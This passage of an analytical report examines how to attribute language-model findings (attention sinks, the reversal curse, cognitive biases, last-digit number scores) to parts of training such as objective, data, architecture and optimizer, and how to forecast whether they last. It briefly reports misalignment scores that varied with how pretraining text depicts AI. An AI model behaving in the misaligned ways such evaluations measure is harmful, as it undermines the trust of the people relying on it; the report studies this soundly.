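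If the parts interact, the formula needs another term:

y(a, b) = m + f(a) + g(b) + h(a, b)

The effect of the new optimizer is now g(b′) − g(b) + h(a, b′) − h(a, b), which depends on a. Four runs are enough to check for this:

I = y(a′, b′) − y(a′, b) − y(a, b′) + y(a, b)

Apart from random variation, I is zero if the effects are additive.

Whether effects add can depend on the scale of measurement. The area of the farmer's field is its length times its width, but the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of length and width, so the effects add on that scale. If a change raises the result in one setting and lowers it in another, no rescaling that keeps the results in the same order can make the effects add, because the change will still have opposite effects in the two settings.

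In his 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer this because separate physical laws give the two forces, and the forces add. Sober concludes that we can ask how much each cause contributes only if the causes work in a common currency, as forces do.

Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, disagrees. Suppose two lightning bolts strike a pool of chemicals and start a reaction that neither bolt has enough energy to start alone. Their energies are in the same units, but we can't give the larger bolt more of the credit, since the reaction either happens or doesn't. Northcott instead requires that at least one cause could produce some of the effect without the other.

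The objective and the data fail this condition. The log loss can't be computed without text, and text doesn't train anything unless there is an objective. But Northcott allows us to compare changes in two causes even when both are indispensable. Speech requires both a brain and vocal cords, yet a severe stroke can impair it far more than a hoarse throat does. Researchers make this kind of comparison when they start from a working training recipe and change one part.

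### Three architectures and two optimizers

Fu and colleagues trained three architectures with each of two optimizers in their study of numbers. The scores for the last digit show how interaction between causes affects claims about which one deserves credit.

| Architecture | AdamW | Muon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 | +13.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 | +8.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 | −3.4 |

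The average change of +6.0 does not describe any of the three well. It is less than half the Transformer's gain, and Mamba-2's change was negative.

The effect of architecture is just as unstable. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba-2 raises the score by 8.0 with AdamW and lowers it by 8.7 with Muon. The average change is −0.35, so someone who looked only at averages would conclude that the choice of architecture hardly matters.

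In the runs labelled Muon, AdamW still updated the embeddings, with the same learning rate as in the other runs. Muon updated only the weight matrices in the rest of the network. The optimizer's effect on the embeddings must therefore have come largely through the rest of the network, which may be why the effect depended on the architecture.

The drop for Mamba-2 is the smallest change and the least certain. Each score is an average over 30 runs, but these seem to be repeated fits of the classifier rather than repeated training of the network, so the drop could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues also list only one learning-rate setting per optimizer, so the pattern might change with better tuning for each architecture.

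When causes interact, a common response is to divide up the variation in the results instead of the results themselves. Lewontin's main target was this method, the analysis of variance, which geneticists use to estimate what share of the differences between people is due to genes. It gives the following shares for the table.

| Architectures included | Optimizer | Architecture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
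| All three | 34% | 20% | 46% |
| Transformer and Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 17% | 5% |

Leaving out Mamba-2 more than doubles the optimizer's share, although neither optimizer has changed. Lewontin argued that these shares depend on which cases are included and how common each one is. An objective that every developer used would get a share of zero, however much it mattered.

Lewontin also shows that holding one cause fixed can increase the variation, rather than reduce it by that cause's share. The six scores have a variance of 26.4, but the two Transformer scores alone have a variance of 44.2, because the Transformer is the architecture most sensitive to the optimizer. Northcott later extended this critique and also concluded that analysis of variance is a poor measure of the strength of causes.

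### Averaging over the order of changes

Another method, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of dividing gains among people who cooperate. Suppose a developer switches from a Transformer trained with AdamW to Mamba-2 trained with Muon, and the score rises by 4.6, from 72.1 to 76.7. How much of the rise each change seems to cause depends on which is made first, so the Shapley value averages each change's effect over both orders.

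| Order | Credit to the optimizer | Credit to the architecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer first | +13.3 | −8.7 | +4.6 |
| Architecture first | −3.4 | +8.0 | +4.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +4.95 | −0.35 | +4.6 |

This repairs two faults, because the credits always add up to the total and nobody has to choose an order arbitrarily. It is a reasonable way to divide a bill or a prize, where people have to agree on some division.

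Switching to Muon gains 13.3 points for the Transformer and loses 3.4 for Mamba-2. The optimizer's credit of 4.95 is the average of these two effects, and no change a developer could make would have that effect. Similarly, the Shapley value gives each of the two lightning bolts half the credit, although neither bolt alone would start any part of the reaction.

The credits also depend on the starting point. If the developer had started from Gated DeltaNet with AdamW and ended with the same Mamba-2 network, the total gain would have been 7.0, with 2.35 credited to the optimizer and 4.65 to the architecture. The optimizer's share would have been 34% instead of 108%. A claim that the optimizer "accounts for" some percentage of the final network's score is therefore incomplete without a stated starting network.

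The method also requires many more training runs as the number of parts grows. With six parts (objective, data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer and scale), trying every combination of an old and a new version of each takes 64 runs. Some combinations may be impossible, since a new objective can require labels that the old data lack.

### Why models attend to the first token

Transformers give a surprising amount of attention to the first token of a text, even when it carries no useful information. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Several papers have looked for the cause and reached different conclusions.

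Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions. At position i, a head gives each available position j a score sᵢⱼ and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't give every token a weight of zero. If it gives five tokens equal scores, each gets 20% of the attention, and all their contents enter the result. If it then raises the first token's score by 5, that token gets 97%. This lets the head do almost nothing, as long as the first token contributes almost nothing to the result.

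Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, varied many parts of training, mostly in models with about 60 million parameters trained on about 5 billion tokens of text. They counted the heads whose attention to the first token averaged more than 30%.

| Change to the standard run | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| Weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 41.1% |
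| First two tokens of each training passage replaced at random | 2.0% (14.1% on the second token) |
| Each head given an extra learned slot with no content | 0.0% (73.3% on the extra slot) |
| Softmax replaced by sigmoid weights that still add up to 1 | 30.2% |
| Softmax replaced by sigmoid weights with no fixed total | 0.4% |

In the last row, the weights are independent, so a head can make all of them small. That model predicted text about as well as the standard one. At 1 billion parameters, the same replacement cut the figure from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. (For heads whose weights have no fixed total, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights before counting.)

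The experiments they grouped under the loss function varied weight decay, the length of an opening prefix, and how far back each position could attend. Under this report's convention, these are mostly changes to the optimizer and the architecture. Every model still learned by minimising the log loss on next tokens, so the study can't establish how much the sink depends on that loss.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks force a softmax network to form a sink. In the example task, each sequence contains one trigger token. The network must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax network with a low enough error on this task must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

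Suppose instead that the network gives substantial attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. To keep the output near zero, the network must reduce that token's content to almost nothing before averaging. But it processes the token the same way at the trigger, where the correct output depends on that content. Two inputs that differ only in this token would then get nearly the same output at the trigger, although their correct outputs differ.

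For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a network that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the first token. It uses ReLU attention, which allows all the attention weights to be zero. Heads in real models seem to perform similar tasks. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and mostly dormant on Wikipedia text.

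Rizwan and colleagues then reached an apparently opposite conclusion: "The training objective produces the sink, not the architecture." They trained softmax networks with about 1 million parameters to find a value planted in filler text and report it at the end. The loss either covered only the answer or also included the next-token loss at every position, with a weight of 0.3.

| What the loss covered | Average attention on the first token | Three separate runs | Correct answers |
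|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 31.6% | 45.5%, 8.9%, 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Only the answer | 4.9% | 5.1%, 4.6%, 5.0% | 33.3% |

Spreading attention evenly would give the first token about 1%. The difference between the two versions is large, but one of the runs with the full loss had only a small sink. A network could get 25% by reporting any planted value at random, so neither version had learned much of the task, and their similar accuracy is weak evidence that the sink was useless.

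The control also can't rule out architecture as a cause, because both versions used softmax. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the sink to the requirement that softmax weights add up to 1. Describing the two versions as having different objectives also needs some care, because they differ only in loss weights fixed in advance, which count as data under the convention above.

### Necessary, sufficient or making a difference

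Lewontin warned against confusing two questions: which of two alternative causes produced a result, and how causes that work together produced it. "The objective, not the architecture" answers the first question, but the evidence on sinks mostly concerns the second. Three terms help to keep the claims apart, each relative to a stated range of networks:

- A factor is necessary if no network in the range forms a sink without it.
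- It is sufficient if every network in the range that has it forms a sink.
- It makes a difference in a given setting if changing it there, with everything else fixed, changes the sink.

Ran-Milo proves that softmax, the trigger task and a low error are together sufficient for a sink. The word "necessary" in the paper's title describes the sink. The theorem doesn't show that softmax is necessary, though the title is easy to misread that way. Gu and colleagues also found sinks with sigmoid weights that add up to 1, and Ran-Milo notes that the argument extends to other kinds of attention with a similar constraint on the total.

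Next-token prediction isn't sufficient to produce attention sinks, because Gu and colleagues used it to train models that formed almost none. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, since Ran-Milo cites other researchers who found sinks in diffusion language models and image models. Rizwan and colleagues' result is of the third kind. In their small softmax networks, whether the loss covered every position made a large difference.

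This also fits the theorem, which relies on the network having to output zero wherever there is no trigger. If the loss covered only the trigger position, outputs elsewhere wouldn't matter, and a softmax network could average all the tokens except the first at every position. It would get arbitrarily close to the right answer at the trigger with almost no attention on the first token.

| Attention weights | Loss covers every position | Loss covers only the answer |
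|---|---|---|
| Must add up to 1 | Usually a large sink | Little or no sink |
| No fixed total | Little or no sink | Not tested in these studies |

The studies measured sinks differently and in different networks, so we can't subtract one figure from another. But if the missing case also has no sink, as seems likely, the two factors are like the lightning bolts. Removing either one removes the sink, so we can't sensibly say which contributed more.

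*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines where the sink forms and traces it to the averaging that attention performs. Averaging several tokens reduces the variance of the result, but the first position can attend only to itself, so its result keeps a higher variance. Li and colleagues could create sinks at chosen positions by changing which tokens a position could attend to or by increasing the variance of its representation. Their account helps explain why the sink lands on the first token, and is compatible with the idea that the fixed total creates the need for a sink.

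*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separates the effect of the first position from that of the special marker many models place there. In three models, the researchers swapped this marker with the token at position 16. A sink appeared at the marker's new position, and another remained at the first position, though its strength varied between models. Unlike with the lightning bolts, either factor can produce a sink without the other. Someone who removed only the marker would still find a sink and could wrongly conclude that the marker had no effect.

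### What an experiment can still support

When causes interact, we can't give each one a general share of the credit, but we can still measure the effect of a change. Lewontin recommended studying what biologists call the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the result for each combination of causes. The six scores from Fu and colleagues are a small example. In networks of about 300 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, replacing AdamW with Muon changed the score by −3.4 to +13.3 points, depending on the architecture. That range is more useful than the average of 6.0 to someone choosing an optimizer for a fourth architecture, because it shows that the change could lower the score.

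A stronger claim is possible when a change has a similar effect in every setting tested. In Allen-Zhu's comparisons, adding Canon layers raised a Transformer's average score by 0.8 to 1.5 points across three model sizes and two amounts of training text. The effect is close to additive across those settings, so "about one point" describes it fairly well. It could still differ under another objective, because those runs all used the same one.

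A proof can cover far more settings than an experiment. Ran-Milo's theorem applies to every softmax network that does the trigger task well enough, however it was trained, including networks nobody has built. But it covers only that task, so it applies to a commercial model only as far as that model's heads do similar work.

A single exception refutes a claim that something is necessary or sufficient, so small experiments can settle some general questions. Gu and colleagues needed only one well-trained model without sinks to show that next-token prediction doesn't always produce them. Measuring how much a factor matters takes more runs. Rizwan and colleagues' three runs with the full loss ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. They also compared softmax with a gated version, and they treat the 5.5-point difference as inconclusive because it was much smaller than that spread.

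## Choosing a classification of roots

Anyone who reports the effect of a change in training has to name the part that changed, and a short list of names limits what they can report. Someone who has only "objective" and "everything else" can't distinguish an effect of the text from an effect of the optimizer. Several groups have published longer lists. Three findings are useful for comparing them:

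- Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, make false statements, especially about facts that appear only once in the training text.
- Models trained by next-token prediction often fail to recall a fact in reverse (the reversal curse).
- In *Alignment Pretraining*, misalignment scores depended on how the training text depicted AI.

### The objective and everything else

The simplest classification has two classes, the objective and the recipe. It is a reconstruction of how people talk, not a published scheme.

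The best reasons to keep this classification are that anyone can apply it and that the loss has changed less than the other parts of training. Zhang and colleagues cite ten papers from 2025 and 2026 that modify Muon, an optimizer that only appeared in 2024, but all of their own training runs minimise the same log loss. If one part stays the same while the others change, it makes sense to ask first whether a finding depends on that part.

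Most major models have kept the decoder-only Transformer as well as the same loss. So the argument from stability supports separating the stable parts of training from the changing ones, which would group the architecture with the objective instead of with the rest of the recipe.

The two-way split also classifies the three findings poorly. The misalignment scores belong to the recipe, since they changed while the loss stayed the same, but "recipe" doesn't specify whether the text, the tokenizer or the optimizer was responsible. The other two findings fall under both classes. In one, the log loss pushes a model towards calibration, while the text determines how many facts appear only once. In the other, next-token prediction on a fact in one order never trains the reverse prediction, but developers can fix that by preparing the text differently.

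### Task, distribution and architecture

McCoy and colleagues use three factors from a 1990 book by the psychologist John Anderson, who argued that the problem a mind solves depends on its goal, its environment and its computational limits. Each factor can cause trouble when a system that developed for one purpose has to serve another.

| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in a language model | Example of a mismatch in humans | Limitations listed for language models |
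|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task: next-word prediction | Back pain, because the mammalian body evolved for four legs | Difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning; inability to change text already written |
| Environment | Training distribution: Internet text | A craving for fatty food, which used to be scarce | Societal biases and spurious correlations; memorised oddities of one dataset |
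| Computational limits | Architecture: a Transformer | The blind spot in each eye | Sensitivity to tokenization and other input formatting; trouble combining familiar parts in new ways |

The scheme also covers strengths. For example, next-word prediction gives a network practice at many tasks, because predicting what follows "In summary" requires summarising.

Some of the placements are debatable. McCoy and colleagues list the inability to change earlier text under the training task. To illustrate it, they asked GPT-4 for the price of a pen that costs $2 less than a pencil, when the two together cost $2.50. When GPT-4 had to answer before explaining, it answered $1.25. Its explanation then correctly put the pencil at $2.25 but gave 2.25 − 2 as 1.25, which matched the answer it had already written. When it reasoned first, it correctly answered $0.25. But part of the problem is the procedure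 for generating text, which adds words and never removes them. A developer could change that procedure without retraining the network, and it isn't one of the three factors.

Tokenization comes under architecture because McCoy and colleagues treat the input format as part of the model. It could equally come under data, since a program splits the text before it reaches the network. The choice affects how to classify one of their results. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% when they were written as words in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). McCoy and colleagues call this sensitivity to wording and attribute it to training on language rather than ideas. But words in alternating capitals are rare in Internet text and probably break into unusual tokens, so the result could belong to any of the three factors.

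McCoy and colleagues call all eleven limitations in their full list "embers of autoregression", including those they place under distribution or architecture. The label names only one of the three factors, which may be why people remember only that one. They also warn that explaining a system by its goal can be incomplete or misleading, citing Gould and Lewontin's 1979 criticism of such explanations in biology.

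Their scheme classifies the three findings clearly better than the two-way split does. The misalignment scores go under distribution, next to societal biases. False statements about one-off facts go under both task and distribution. The reversal curse involves all three factors, because Jeon and colleagues found that success in the reverse direction depends partly on how the network encodes position. But the scheme has no place for the optimizer or the random starting weights.

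### Learning rules, optimizers and chance

In 2019, Richards and colleagues proposed a similar list for neuroscience, in which researchers would describe brains, like artificial networks, by their objective functions, learning rules and architectures. A learning rule determines how connections change with experience, so its counterpart in a language model is the optimizer. The list omits training data. That may suit the study of animals, whose surroundings researchers mostly take as given, but it means that no class covers the misalignment scores.

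*Beyond the reducing valve* describes a later version of this approach that adds training data as a fourth dimension. It also cites a large comparison in which models with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. If several combinations of causes can lead to the same result, we can't identify its root from the result alone, even with a good list of possible roots.

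Gu and colleagues, in their work on attention sinks, derived four classes from the formula for pretraining:

minimise over θ: E[ L(p_θ(X)) ], with X drawn from p_data

The optimizer does the minimising, p_data is the data distribution, L is the loss and p_θ depends on the architecture. The formula is a good basis for a list because anything that affects training has to enter it or affect how the minimising is done. The tokenizer has no symbol of its own, but it determines the units that make up X and how many probabilities the network outputs.

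Zhang and colleagues use a "training triplet" of optimizer, architecture and data stream. The loss isn't on the list because they never vary it. The weights after t steps are

θₜ = F(A, θ₀, D, t)

where A is the optimizer, θ₀ the starting weights (which also specify the architecture) and D the stream of training text in the order the network reads it. F is deterministic, so the same triplet always leads to the same network. On this account, chance isn't an extra ingredient. It is the part of θ₀ and D that nobody chose deliberately.

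The classification should name chance as a root, because its effects can be as large as those researchers are looking for. *Physics of Language Models* reports that benchmark scores varied substantially among models with 1.3 billion parameters that read the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models kept recognisable traces of their random seed after training.

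Combining these lists and adding separate classes for the tokenizer and scale gives seven classes: objective, data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer, scale and chance. This list was compiled for this report, not taken from a publication. It can help separate findings that have been grouped together. For example, people call both a wrong birthday and a miscounted letter hallucinations, but the wrong birthday depends on the objective and the data, while the miscount may depend on the tokenizer. However, each extra class requires more training runs to separate it from the others, and few studies have the budget for them.

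### Pretraining, finetuning or chance

One can also classify findings by training phase. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates which phase gives language models cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. People with a framing bias, for example, prefer a treatment that 90% of patients survive to one that 10% die from.

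Each test compares two versions of a question, one of which contains something that shouldn't affect the answer. In a test for anchoring, the neutral version asks how much to allocate for some purpose. The other version first asks whether the amount should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Comparing models before and after finetuning is not enough to show that finetuning is the source of a bias. On one measure of belief bias (letting prior beliefs affect a judgement about logic), OLMo-7B's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after finetuning, and T5-11B's went from −0.03 to 0.50. But the two models also had different finetuning data, so the scores could have moved in opposite directions because of the data or because of the pretrained networks.

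Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each of two pretrained networks on its own set of instructions and on the other network's set, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, then measured 32 biases in every model.

On the biases where the two models had differed, most versions of OLMo kept their negative scores and most versions of T5 kept their positive ones, whichever instructions they had learned from. Across all 32 biases, models that shared a pretrained network were on average 11% closer to each other than models that didn't, while sharing finetuning data made them only 4% closer. Bias scores also varied between seeds, slightly more than scores on a test of knowledge did. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned also grouped by pretrained network.

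Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. That is a fair description of how the models group, but the belief-bias scores look more like an interaction between pretraining and finetuning. The bias was close to zero before finetuning, and its direction afterward depended on the pretrained network.

"Pretraining" also covers several factors. OLMo learned by predicting the next token and T5 by restoring missing passages, but they also differ in training text, architecture and size. Llama 2 and Mistral both learned by next-token prediction, so pretrained networks can differ in their biases even with the same objective. The study doesn't establish which part of pretraining is responsible. It also had only one pretraining run for each network, so some of what it attributes to pretraining could be due to chance in that run.

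A more informative design would pretrain the same network on different texts and then finetune each version the same way. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this as too expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* used essentially this design, so it can trace a difference in misalignment scores to the text and not just to pretraining as a whole.

The table shows where the three findings would fall under four of the published schemes. The placements are inferences from how each scheme defines its classes.

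| Scheme | False statements by base models | Reversal curse | Misalignment scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Objective function; no class for the text | Objective function and architecture; no class for the text | No class |
| Gu and colleagues | Loss and data distribution | Loss, data distribution and architecture | Data distribution |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data stream; no class for the loss | Data stream and architecture; no class for the loss | Data stream |
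| Itzhak and colleagues | Pretraining, since base models have had nothing else | Whichever phase teaches the fact | Pretraining, weakened by later training |

### Dividing the objective and the data

"Loss" and "objective" are broad classes themselves. Next-token prediction combines at least three choices:

- **Scoring:** the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token.
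- **Order:** the network predicts each token from the ones before it.
- **Targets:** every token in the text counts towards the loss.

This three-way division is the report's own, but parts of it appear in the literature. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) separates scoring from order by treating log-loss minimisation as the general aim of language modelling and left-to-right prediction as only one way to pursue it. Its masked diffusion model, LLaDA, minimises a bound on the log loss and can predict tokens in any order. On six tasks, LLaDA did about as well as the paper's own autoregressive baselines, which were trained on the same data. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse.

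The division separates two findings that people tend to attribute to next-token prediction as a whole. The scoring is the part relevant to false statements by base models, and it favours calibrated probabilities whatever the order of prediction. The scoring doesn't have to use a logarithm either. For example, the penalty could be the square of one minus the probability given to the word that occurs. If "blue" follows "The sky is" in 90% of cases and the network gives "blue" a probability of q, the average penalty is 0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q². This is lowest when q is 0.9, as with the log loss. So the class could be narrowed further to penalties that are lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

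The reversal curse has little to do with scoring. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that avoiding it requires training the network to predict the source entity (the A in "A is B"), so the curse depends on the targets and on the text the network has read when it predicts them.

Researchers who name the order of prediction and the targets separately can also agree on the root of the reversal curse without deciding whether that order is part of the objective or the data.

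Features of the data can be classified by how widely they occur. Some occur in nearly all human text, such as the pattern in every language that a few words are very common and most are rare. Others are specific to a single collection. McCoy and colleagues describe several models that kept writing about the Boat Race, a rowing contest between Oxford and Cambridge. The models were trained on Wikipedia articles that happened to include 159 about the race, one for each year, which repeated some sentences word for word.

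Many features fall in between. The 13-place cipher is popular in Internet text, but presumably not in printed books. Even two collections of web pages can differ in ways that affect what a network learns. Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained on FineWeb with networks trained on C4. Both datasets come at least partly from the same web archive. They measured how closely the networks agreed on which batches of new text were harder to predict. The agreement fell at first, rose to a fairly high level, and then declined again. When both networks were trained on FineWeb, the agreement became very close early in training and stayed that way.

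The division by breadth, also assembled for this report, often splits a finding in two. Nearly all large collections of text contain facts that appear only once, but the share of such facts and the minimum rate of false statements both depend on the collection. Texts also commonly give a fact in only one order, though the facts given this way vary. The misalignment scores depend on narrower features, such as discussion of AI, which text from the nineteenth century wouldn't contain. The documents about well-behaved AI were narrower still, because the researchers had them written for the experiment.

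### Classifying by range instead of cause

One can also classify a finding by the conditions under which it holds and leave its cause open. This avoids attributing shares of the result to factors that interact, and resembles the norm of reaction that Lewontin recommended.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that changing the optimizer has a nearly uniform effect. This held at learning rates from 0.25 to 1.25 times the best value, and in the worst of ten random seeds. The result was weaker when they tested the networks on academic papers or code instead of web pages, and it didn't clearly appear on random tokens.

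The range given for a finding should also list what stayed the same. The title of Michaelov and colleagues' paper describes the phases they found as consistent across architecture, training data and scale. To compare architectures, they trained 18 models, six seeds for each of three designs. All 18 used the same tokenizer and read the same sequences at the same steps. This makes the comparison cleaner, but those runs can't show whether the phases also occur with other tokenizers.

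The table classifies the three findings by range. Like the scheme itself, it is assembled here from separate studies.

| Finding | Where it holds | Limits or exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| False statements by base models | By proof, in any calibrated model of text that contains one-off arbitrary facts | The proof for one-off facts doesn't extend to facts that a model can work out from others |
| Reversal curse | In experiments with next-token prediction on facts given in one order | It is much weaker in masked diffusion models, and a damaged copy of the fact placed before the intact one reduces it |
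| Misalignment scores | In four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained once and tested on two-choice scenarios | OpenAI found smaller differences on the same scenarios after post-training for reasoning, and mostly none in realistic conversations |

Ranges have two weaknesses. They depend on how much testing people have done, so a finding may look narrow only because it is new. The misalignment result has the narrowest range of the three, but far fewer researchers have tested it than have tested the reversal curse. Ranges also don't directly show developers what to change. Developers who know that the reversal curse is weaker in masked diffusion models might replace the whole training method, even though preparing the text differently can also help.

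The most useful description therefore gives a cause, as specific as the experiments allow, and the range of conditions in which it was tested. For the cognitive biases, the cause is "pretraining", because Itzhak and colleagues didn't separate its parts. For the misalignment scores, the cause is the text about AI, tested in models of one size. For the reversal curse, the cause is that training never makes the network predict the source entity from the other one. Researchers have tested this in networks with one-way and two-way attention, on artificial relations and facts about fictional celebrities.

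## Forecasting which findings will last

To forecast how long a finding will last from its cause, we have to identify the change in training that would remove the cause and estimate how likely developers are to make it. The reversal curse, for example, should fade if developers start training networks to predict the source entity, either by hiding it in some of the text or by adopting an objective that does so by design.

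### How the classification changes the forecast

People who divide training into just the objective and the recipe can forecast either that a finding will last as long as next-token prediction does or that it could end with the next model. Finer classes often lead to a different forecast. The table's forecasts are inferences from the experiments on each finding.

| Finding | Forecast with two classes | Forecast with finer classes |
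|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | Lasts as long as next-token prediction | Could end sooner, if developers prepare text so that the network also predicts the source entity |
| Periodic pattern in number embeddings | Ends with next-token prediction, since people attributed it to that | Outlasts next-token prediction, because the frequency of numbers in the text is enough to produce it |
| False statements about one-off facts | Lasts as long as next-token prediction | Outlasts it if the new objective also favours calibration, but the bound falls if the text repeats more facts |
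| Less misalignment after documents about well-behaved AI | May not last, because recipes change often | Depends on the text about AI and on the post-training that follows |

The two-way split can be wrong in either direction. It makes the reversal curse look too durable and the number pattern too fragile.

### How far each change had gone by late 2026

Diffusion is the main alternative to next-token prediction, and companies now sell diffusion models. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reported the October release of Mercury 3, a diffusion model built for speed. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, the model is more than 40 times larger than the company's first, writes over 1,000 tokens per second, and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Those two are fast, cheap models, well behind the strongest from OpenAI and Anthropic.

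A model that writes by diffusion may still have learned mostly by next-token prediction. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google trained Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, to refine blocks of 256 tokens at once. This took less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. The new model can still write one token at a time, with only slightly worse results. Findings from next-token pretraining could therefore still hold for it.

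Training a diffusion model from scratch still takes more compute than training an autoregressive model. People used to put the ratio at about 16 to 1. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* lowers this to 12.8 by scoring each model on the order in which it generates tokens, and to 3.0 for an encoder-decoder model that works in blocks of four tokens. But such models generate their blocks from left to right, so the version that needs the least compute is also the closest to next-token prediction. Nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, commonly of 4 to 32 tokens.

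The block size affects which findings would stop holding. The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" is much longer than four tokens, so a model with four-token blocks would learn to predict the title from the name but never the name from the title. It should therefore still have the reversal curse for this fact.

The same applies to the order of answers and reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that autoregressive models become much less accurate when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, while masked diffusion models stay about as accurate. Diffusion models tend to fill in the tokens they predict with the most confidence first, so they fill in the final answer after most of the reasoning. A diffusion model that generates text in 32-token blocks would have to produce the answer in the first block, before most of the reasoning, so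 it would probably lose accuracy as autoregressive models do.

Some reasoning models use hybrid architectures, which combine attention with recurrent layers. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, and one of the models, from NVIDIA, combines Transformer and Mamba layers. The researchers chose the models for variety, so this share doesn't indicate how common hybrids are. Findings about attention could still apply to a hybrid's attention layers. Recurrent networks have trouble recalling a birth year after 2,000 tokens of other text, but this may matter less in hybrids because their attention layers can access the earlier text directly.

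Byte-level input would remove the tokenizer and have the network read roughly one letter at a time. The strongest models show little sign of this change, and in 2026 Motif 3's developers instead used tokens that can span several words. Bytes would let a network see the letters in "DEEPSEEK", but it would still have to count them. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 16 models to count repeated symbols in 11 formats. The choice of model explained 77% of the variation in how far they could count, and the format only 6%. Changing the input alone may therefore not stop models from miscounting.

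Papers often propose new optimizers, but AdamW is still widely used. The study of diffusion's training compute used it for all its roughly 1,700 models, largely to match earlier work. Most findings about prediction should hold under a new optimizer, since Zhang and colleagues found that changing the optimizer changes the loss almost uniformly. Findings about a network's internal states are less likely to hold, as Fu and colleagues' last-digit scores illustrate.

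Developers already train on rewritten and model-generated text, and a finding can stop holding after small edits to such text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies words that prompt a pretrained model to reason step by step. "Alright" opens 6% of the worked solutions in the midtraining text of Olmo 3, an openly available model. When the researchers changed "Alright" to "Duck" throughout that text, "Duck" became nearly as good a cue. Next, they kept that change and added "Alright" before the one-letter answers in a set of Reddit-based flashcards that made up about 6% of the tokens. Starting with "Alright" then gave lower accuracy than using no cue. The architecture and objective were the same throughout.

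The share of compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to track, because developers rarely publish how they divide it. A large share could erase habits from pretraining, but some remain. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of fine-tuned models that fell back on memorised knowledge when a problem explicitly changed a familiar rule. The examples illustrate such failures but don't show how often they happen.

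### Combining the chances

Suppose that the reversal curse will continue only if developers keep pretraining by next-token prediction, keep using text that gives many facts in one order, and don't add damaged or reversed copies of those facts. Let the chances of these conditions lasting for some agreed period be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (all invented). If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three last is

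0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about 0.50. Someone who attributed the curse to the objective alone would have said 0.9.

Other findings have more than one possible support. McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a reasoning model might still do better on probable answers: generating text favours probable text, and so might choosing between lines of reasoning. Suppose that either is enough, and that their chances of lasting are 0.7 and 0.6. The finding ends only if both fail:

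1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.88

Both calculations assume that the conditions change independently of one another. This is doubtful in training, where a single decision, such as a switch to masked diffusion, often changes several of them at once.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that developers abandon next-token prediction in a way that also removes the other two conditions. If they don't, suppose the other two have chances of 0.89 and 0.78 of lasting, independently of each other. The three conditions' overall chances of lasting are still about 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the chance that all three last is now 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.78, or about 0.62.

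Without any assumption about independence, we can only give limits.

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Either of two enough (0.7, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

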